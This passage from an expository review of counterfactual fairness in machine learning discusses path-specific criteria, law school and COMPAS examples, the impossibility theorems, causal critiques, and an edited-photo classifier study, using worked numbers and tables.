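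Path-specific versions are a more attractive exception. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) applies both the ordinary and the path-specific criterion to the university's 1973 decisions. Its Proposition 28 states that ordinary counterfactual fairness implies equal overall admission rates for men and women if sex, department and admission have no hidden common causes. The proof averages over departments, much as Theorem 5 averages over records. It still holds if a hidden factor affects both department choice and admission, as long as nothing confounds sex. This narrows Silva's exception for confounding to hidden common causes that involve A.

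Under these assumptions, Berkeley's overall gap is evidence that its decisions were not counterfactually fair in the ordinary sense, even though admission rates within departments were similar. Bhadane and colleagues therefore say that ordinary counterfactual fairness has the same weakness here as demographic parity. Without hidden common causes, testing the path-specific version from the 2017 supplement means checking whether men and women have equal admission rates within each department. Berkeley's data were consistent with equal rates, so its admissions pass this test but fail the tests for ordinary counterfactual fairness and demographic parity.

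Selection creates a third exception. Fawkes and colleagues consider a sample, such as law school applicants, selected from a population in which nothing confounds A. They prove that all predictors that are fair under the true model satisfy parity in the sample if and only if selection meets the balancing condition described earlier. When selection does not meet this condition, a modeler who uses a standard model with independent background variables gets parity in the sample but cannot be sure that the predictor is fair under the true model. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that in many settings such methods deliver parity "with no extra causal interpretation". This is a stronger criticism than Theorem 4 because it concerns the models people use and does not depend on inventing one.

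### The law school tests

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six algorithms on the law school data. Two were simple parity rules that adjust the predictions of an ordinary regression on all features, including race and sex. The first rescales each group's predictions to match the mean and standard deviation of the whole population. The second finds each student's percentile within her group and gives her the prediction at that percentile of the whole population.

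They checked parity among four groups, defined by race and sex, with a statistical test that compares the average ranks of the groups' predictions. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that the predictions differ between groups, but a large one is weaker evidence that they match, since distributions with similar average ranks can still have different shapes.

| Predictor | Test error (root mean square) | p-value for parity |
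|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| "Level 1", run as unawareness | 0.933 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rescaling rule | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Percentile rule | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Level 2 passed the parity test, as Theorem 5 predicts, but had the largest error. The parity rules also passed, with smaller errors and much less computation. Level 3 failed the test. Rosenblatt and Witter write that it "ostensibly satisfies counterfactual fairness" but that its background variables depend on race and sex.

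Silva calls such statements meaningless if the causal model is wrong, because a predictor built on a wrong model need not be counterfactually fair. According to the 2017 supplement, parity follows from the model's assumptions and data can falsify it, which supports his view. Level 3 assumes that the error terms are independent of race and sex. Ordinary regression makes residuals uncorrelated with race and sex but not necessarily independent of them, and the residuals for entrance exam scores failed the test (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). The experiment is therefore evidence against the Level 3 model of law students. It also shows a practical use for Theorem 5, because a parity test can expose a wrong model, though it cannot show that a model is right.

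Silva is also puzzled that the experiment uses unawareness in place of Level 1. Rosenblatt and Witter explain that features unaffected by the protected attribute A almost never exist in practice. That is a reason to leave Level 1 out. Because the row labeled "Level 1" reports results for unawareness instead, it provides no evidence about counterfactual fairness.

### Keeping the order within groups

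Level 2 and the parity rules all satisfied demographic parity but ranked individual students very differently. This led Rosenblatt and Witter to propose another criterion, preserving group order, which requires that a student who ranks above another in the same group under the unfair labels or predictions also does so under the fair ones. They believe this would make algorithms more transparent and trustworthy. In a sample of 40 Black men, their two parity rules kept the order of the full regression by design, while the other three algorithms changed it.

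Silva answers that shuffling is to be expected when predictors use different information to predict a noisy outcome. He also doubts that the regression's order is worth preserving. When he applied the percentile rule to the regression's predictions and to students' actual first-year grades, the two resulting orders agreed poorly.

The percentile rule would be counterfactually fair if every student would have the same percentile in any other group as in her own. This restates the assumption that ρ = 1, which can be wrong. Fawkes and colleagues imagine an exceptional applicant with a disability, who would not receive the correction that counterfactual fairness is meant to provide if her percentile were kept fixed.

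Rosenblatt and Witter also prove that counterfactual fairness can conflict with group order. In their example, exactly one of two men is charming, and each is equally likely to be. The predictor favors the charming man if the two are short and the other man if they are tall. Each man has an even chance of a favorable prediction at either height, so the predictor meets the 2017 definition. Yet changing their height reverses their order. Silva objects that the example makes one man's charm depend on the other's, and that counterfactual fairness does not consider such dependence.

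However, the example has a problem even for a single man, because changing his height always reverses his prediction. Loftus and colleagues used the same pattern to argue that average effects are not enough. The 2017 definition allows this pattern because the evidence can't be used to infer who is charming. The stricter version in the supplement, which requires equal predictions with probability one, would reject it. Silva concedes that the 2017 definition misses some cases in which a person's own prediction changes, but he considers them "essentially useless scenarios".

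### Parity among people with the same ability

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) relate the criteria more exactly. They prove that, in their model, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of a background variable, such as students of equal ability. Ability is independent of A and can be recovered from A and X, but X also contains noise, such as the effect of a distracting neighbor on homework. Their counterfactuals use a new random draw of this noise.

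If we draw fresh noise, we don't need to know how a student's noise in one world relates to her noise in the other, which was the difficulty with ρ. But this loosens the notion of the same person, since a student's prediction may change even when her group does not.

Parity at every level of ability implies overall parity, because both groups have the same distribution of ability. But overall parity does not imply parity at every level, as a simulation by Generali Lince and colleagues shows. Ability U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The feature X is U plus noise in one group and −U plus noise in the other, and the outcome is almost equal to X. The most accurate way to achieve overall parity is to subtract 0.5 from X in the first group and add 0.5 in the second. Predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, but people with an ability of 0.8 receive an average prediction of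 0.3 in the first group and −0.3 in the second. The paper measures counterfactual unfairness by squaring the distance between the groups' predictions at each ability level. By this measure, a quarter of the unconstrained model's unfairness remained under overall parity.

On the law school data, with ability estimated by the Level 2 method, the two criteria gave much closer results. Overall parity removed about 91% of this unfairness, and a new method that enforces parity at each level of ability removed about 99%. Their errors were 5.2% and 5.4% above the unconstrained model's, compared with 8.6% for a predictor that used estimated ability alone. This weakens Rosenblatt and Witter's argument from accuracy. Much of Level 2's extra error seems to come from discarding the rest of a student's record, and counterfactual fairness with fresh noise does not require discarding it.

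How closely the two criteria agreed also depended on how the researchers estimated ability. When Generali Lince and colleagues used a neural network instead of the Level 2 model, enforcing overall parity raised measured counterfactual unfairness to more than 16 times that of the unconstrained model. An institution that uses parity in place of counterfactual fairness therefore still needs to defend a causal model, because without one it cannot tell whether parity reduces or increases counterfactual unfairness.

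## What the causal view does to the impossibility results

ProPublica and Northpointe relied on different observational criteria in their public dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica accused Northpointe of racial discrimination because the tool's error rates violated equalized odds. Northpointe answered that its scores satisfied calibration. Loftus and colleagues explain that neither argument could settle the dispute, because Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, had proved that no predictor can satisfy both criteria unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group reoffends. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add that the conflict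 persists even if the criteria need to hold only approximately.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no prediction performs in one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

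Correctly flagged people make up p × TPR of the group, and wrongly flagged people make up (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no wrong flags or no correct ones. Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool with a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6 in both.

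| | Flagged, reoffend | Flagged, do not reoffend | Not flagged, reoffend | Not flagged, do not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 50% | 300 | 75 | 200 | 425 |
| Base rate 20% | 120 | 30 | 80 | 770 |

The tool wrongly flags 75 of 500 non-reoffenders (15%) in the group with the higher reoffending rate, and 30 of 800 (3.75%) in the other. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but non-reoffenders in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged.

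Equality of opportunity holds in this table because it requires only equal true positive rates (TPR), and PPV is also equal. The conflict that Kusner and colleagues discussed in 2017 is between equality of opportunity and predictive parity for both predictions, which also requires that people who are not flagged be equally likely to stay out of trouble in each group. Here 68% of them do in one group and about 91% in the other. TPR, PPV and this last rate together normally determine the base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot share all three.

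Kusner and colleagues write that the two criteria are irreconcilable if A and Y are associated, unless Ŷ determines Y. Another exception is a tool that flags every future reoffender and has a PPV of 0.8 in both groups, which satisfies both criteria despite making mistakes. It still violates equalized odds because its false positive rates are 25% and 6.25% at the base rates above.

### Changing the target

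Kusner and colleagues do not dispute the theorems, but they ask why a fair predictor should try to match Y at all. If A and Y have no common cause, they reason, an association between them means that A causes Y. A predictor that reproduces Y then also reproduces A's influence on it. Equalized odds and calibration both allow this because they use Y as the standard. Kusner and colleagues would instead predict the part of Y that A does not cause, using variables that are not descendants of A.

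In their loan example, prejudiced employers reject members of group 1, as in the hiring model, and people with jobs repay their loans while people without jobs default. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are qualified. All 500 have jobs in group 0, but only 250 do in group 1. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would lend to 500 people in group 0 and 250 in group 1. It would satisfy equalized odds and calibration, but it would turn away 250 qualified people who would have had jobs, and therefore loans, had they belonged to group 0. A counterfactually fair bank would lend according to qualifications, if it could infer them, and make 500 loans in each group.

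In the example of high-crime regions, the labels themselves are also a problem. A city wants to predict crime by neighborhood to allocate police. Its analyst combines a registry of residents' races and neighborhoods with arrest records, and assigns Y = 1 to residents who have an arrest record. Segregated housing makes neighborhood depend on race, and neighborhoods with more police produce more arrests. Y = 0 means only that the police have not caught someone. Equality of opportunity with respect to arrests therefore does not correct unequal enforcement.

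In a linear version, let X measure how heavily the police patrol a resident's neighborhood, and let U stand for the other social factors and policing practices that affect both residence and arrest:

X = 2A + U and Y = 3U + X

Since U = X − 2A, a regression on X and A recovers Y exactly, as 4X − 6A. In terms of U, this is 4U + 2A, so two residents with the same U but different races get scores two points apart. (The 2017 supplement prints a different coefficient for U, apparently in error, but its conclusion that this regression is unfair still follows.) If A is 0 or 1 with even odds, the best counterfactually fair prediction is 4U + 1. This still predicts arrests rather than crimes, so if the police watch some residents closely for reasons unrelated to race, those residents will get high scores.

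Loftus and colleagues also identify a case in which the criteria are compatible. If no causal path connects A and Y, a predictor built only from non-descendants of A satisfies both equalized odds and calibration. The result also requires that nothing used in the prediction shares a cause with A. In the red car example, aggression determines accidents and race does not. Even if luck also affects accidents, race remains independent of both the outcome and a prediction based on aggression. Base rates are therefore equal, which is one of the exceptions the impossibility theorems allow.

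Kusner and coauthors' general answer relies on the same exception. Their new target is constructed to be independent of A, so the groups have equal base rates for it. The theorems still hold for the recorded Y, so the conflict disappears only if one agrees to stop using Y as the standard.

The new target does not guarantee equal error rates either. In the earlier example, the exam measured ability exactly in group 0 but with noise in group 1. If a university admits everyone whose estimated ability exceeds 1, it admits every group 0 applicant whose true ability exceeds 1, but only about a third of such applicants from group 1.

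### Real risks behind equal scores

When the bank lends according to qualifications, its borrowers in the two groups have equal scores but different risks of default. All 500 borrowers in group 0 repay, but 250 of the 500 in group 1 default because prejudice has kept them out of work despite their qualifications.

A reviewer of the 2017 paper asked what happens when discrimination continues after a fair decision, for example because customers avoid businesses owned by women. In the supplement, Kusner and colleagues admit that banks may find it unfair to have to lend at rates that do not match the chances of success. But they say they believe fair lending could increase the number of successful businesses owned by women, which could gradually weaken the prejudice. They suggest that causal models could one day help estimate such effects.

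Silva considers the objection from the borrower's side in his 2024 note. He imagines a business owner who faces ethnic prejudice in the community, and asks whether a loan helps this applicant, "given that the risk is real", since a borrower who fails is left in debt, just as a student who fails has lost time and money. Silva answers that institutions should not be fatalistic. A bank could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank the remaining applicants by counterfactually fair scores. Society could also share the burden of failure through government or charity funds or tax incentives for banks, and universities could offer struggling students a quick transfer to a more suitable program.

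This is a reasonable policy for loans, but it concedes much of the critics' point. The bank in Silva's proposal needs an accurate forecast of repayment as well as a fair score, so calibration to Y still matters for part of its decision. The proposal is also harder to apply to COMPAS. If a court releases someone whose fair score understates the real risk, a future victim may be harmed, and a fund cannot fully compensate for that. But recorded reoffending may reflect biased policing, in which case part of the recorded risk is not real. Someone has to judge how much of the gap between the fair score and the recorded risk comes from real risk and how much from biased policing.

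### What causal criteria cost in decisions

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that causal criteria can harm the people they are supposed to protect. They consider a college that has a limited number of places and knows only the race and test score of each applicant. Decision-makers value graduation and may also value diversity, so the benefit of admitting an applicant is her probability of graduating, plus a bonus λ if she belongs to an underrepresented group. People may disagree about the size of λ, but it cannot be negative.

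The main theorem of *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* states that, for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. This means that every decision-maker the theorem considers would prefer another policy with no more places. "Almost every" means that exceptions are as rare as drawing exactly one half when picking a random number between 0 and 1. The theorem also covers path-specific fairness and a causal version of equalized odds, and the paper notes that a similar problem affects non-causal criteria.

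They illustrate the theorem with 100,000 hypothetical applicants. One racial group has had fewer educational opportunities, so its average preparation and scores are lower. For each causal criterion they plot, some other policy yields both more graduates and more students from that group. Counterfactual fairness has the most extreme result, because it requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of preparation or race.

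A smaller example shows why. Suppose that scores are either high or low, and that any applicant might have had either score if they had belonged to the other group. Counterfactual fairness then requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal a weighted average of the chances of high and low scorers in the other group. Take whichever of the four kinds of applicant (high and low scorers in each group) has the best chance. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance being averaged equals it, so both kinds of applicant in the other group must have that same chance. The fourth kind must have it too, because its chance is an average of theirs.

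The argument depends on uncertainty about the counterfactual score. In the red car model, U can be calculated exactly from a driver's race and car preference, so each driver has only one possible counterfactual and an insurer can be fair without a lottery. When U is uncertain, the 2017 algorithm also avoids a lottery by averaging scores, but those averages may not satisfy the definition exactly, as the exam example showed.

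Silva does not mention this work, but makes a general point that could serve as a reply. Counterfactual fairness restricts the information used in a prediction, and an institution can add other aims when it turns predictions into decisions. A university might predict first-year grades fairly and then reserve a minimum number of places for students from a particular background. Silva writes that anyone who expects counterfactual fairness by itself to solve problems of allocation or Pareto optimality has misunderstood it.

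The reply is only partly convincing. Silva acknowledges that the 2017 abstract uses "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably, and in the paper's loan example Ŷ is the actual decision to lend. Nilforoshan and colleagues explicitly follow that usage. Their result therefore counts against counterfactual fairness as a rule for final decisions, a use that the 2017 paper's wording at least suggests. It is a weaker objection to using fair predictions as one of several inputs to a decision.

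### Matching the criterion to the source of bias

Kusner and colleagues infer that A causes Y if the two are associated and nothing confounds them. Selection can also produce such an association, as in the example of police stops. Anthis and Veitch use this possibility to connect counterfactual fairness to the criteria that conflict in the impossibility theorems. They show that the criterion it matches depends on how bias entered the data.

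They make three assumptions. First, nothing else in the model causes A. Second, the association between A and Y is "purely spurious", by which they mean that, once we know A, the only information about Y in the features X comes from W, the part of X that A does not affect. Third, the causal graph is faithful, meaning that no two variables are independent merely because causal effects cancel exactly. A counterfactually fair predictor then uses only W.

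- **Measurement error** makes counterfactual fairness equivalent to demographic parity. For example, race may affect whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether someone commits it. W is then independent of race, and so is any prediction based on W.
- **Selection on the label** makes it equivalent to equalized odds. A medical dataset may contain only people who had laboratory tests, and both having the disease and being well-off may make testing more likely. W and A are then associated only through the disease, so the association vanishes among people with the same disease status.
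- **Selection on predictors** makes it equivalent to calibration. A bank may have data only on people who became its customers, which depends on their finances and on A. If repayment depends only on W, then A adds no information about repayment once W is known.

In an invented version of the medical case, each group has 1,000 people, of whom 200 are sick, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. In the better-off group, 180 sick and 400 healthy people are tested. In the other group, 90 sick and 80 healthy people are. A predictor that flags everyone with the warning sign satisfies equalized odds in the data, because it flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both groups. In the better-off group, it flags about 32% of tested people, and about 78% of those flagged are sick. In the other group, it flags about 47%, and about 90% of those flagged are sick. The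 predictor fails demographic parity and calibration because of who was tested, and changing it to remove these failures would make it treat people with the same warning sign differently.

Anthis and Veitch also prove that fairness need not reduce accuracy in the population of interest. Under selection on predictors, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor in the biased data is also the most accurate predictor of any kind in the unbiased population. This also holds under selection on the label if the overall distribution of Y is the same in both. They give no such guarantee for measurement error.

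They tested these results on the Adult dataset of personal incomes, with a simulated protected attribute A that they assigned to half the people. To make A affect the features, they changed the recorded race of 80% of those with A = 1 to "Other". They then introduced each kind of bias. Their fair predictor averages a model's predictions over the values of A, as Arévalo and Oliva's method does, but weights them by group size. Such averaging produces counterfactual fairness when the purely spurious condition holds. The red car example fails this condition, which is why averaging made matters worse there.

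| Source of bias | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equalized odds gap (points) | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0 | 9 | 82 |
| Selection on the label | 13 | 0 | 22 |
| Selection on predictors | 14 | 8 | 0 |

In each row, the gap rounds to zero for the criterion the theory predicts and is larger for the other two. With measurement error, the fair predictor was less accurate than the ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%). With selection on the label, the fair predictor was about one percentage point more accurate on unbiased data, and with selection on predictors the two were nearly equal.

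The researchers created both the protected attribute and the biases, so the experiment confirms the theory but does not show that real datasets have these structures. The purely spurious condition also excludes the loan example, where A affects employment and employment affects repayment. The equivalences do not help in choosing between criteria in cases like this one, which motivated the 2017 paper.

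Silva warns readers to look for hidden counterfactual assumptions whenever someone reduces counterfactual fairness to a purely statistical criterion. He names the paper by Anthis and Veitch as one to read with this in mind, though he does not identify a specific flaw. The assumption to examine is faithfulness, which rules out cases like Silva's exam counterexample, where parity holds without counterfactual fairness because the effects on individuals cancel out. Anthis and Veitch suggest using methods that enforce parity to achieve counterfactual fairness. But these methods make predictions independent of A even if that requires effects to cancel, so they may violate the faithfulness assumption that would justify using them this way.

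### A test with edited photographs

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the link between the criteria on photographs of faces. They used an image-editing model to change only the apparent sex of people in two standard collections, CelebA and LFW. Five annotators discarded poor edits, which left 230 images from CelebA and 144 from LFW. Five other people then judged that the edits had changed sex correctly in at least 96% of cases and had preserved the other traits they checked in about 94% to 96%.

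The classifiers had to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. Jung and colleagues measured counterfactual unfairness as the share of predictions that changed when a photo was edited to change the person's apparent sex, and group unfairness as the largest gap between the sexes under equalized odds. One training method, counterfactual pairing, pushes a classifier to represent a photo and its edited version in the same way.

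| Training method | Accuracy | Predictions changed by editing sex | Equalized odds gap (points) | Predictions changed by editing hair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 | 15.3% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 | 10.9% |

Counterfactual pairing made the classifier much fairer by the counterfactual measure but slightly less fair by equalized odds. The same happened on LFW, where the share of changed predictions fell from 18.1% to 9.2% and the equalized odds gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

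The researchers attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlate with sex in the photos but are not caused by facial features like beards and jawlines. A classifier that can no longer use the face may rely more on the hair, and the last column of the table supports this explanation. They also prove that, in their model, a counterfactually fair classifier's equalized odds gap has an upper bound that depends on how strongly its predictions respond to such a feature. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, trains a new classifier to match the average of an ordinary classifier's responses to the original and edited photos. It greatly reduced the equalized odds gap but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

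Results from methods designed for group fairness gave further reason to doubt faithfulness. On LFW, one method cut the equalized odds gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points, but editing a person's sex in the image still changed 16.1% of predictions, compared with 18.1% under ordinary training. Jung and colleagues conclude that faithfulness may not hold for these images. The evidence is less uniform than they suggest, since on CelebA the same method more than halved the share of changed predictions.

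The study's main result also depends on what A means. Jung and colleagues define it as visible physical characteristics, so their counterfactual photos keep the person's hair length. If A instead meant sex as a social category, which influences how people wear their hair, a counterfactual photo might need different hair. A classifier that relied on hair length could then fail counterfactual fairness, even if it passed with Jung and colleagues' photos.
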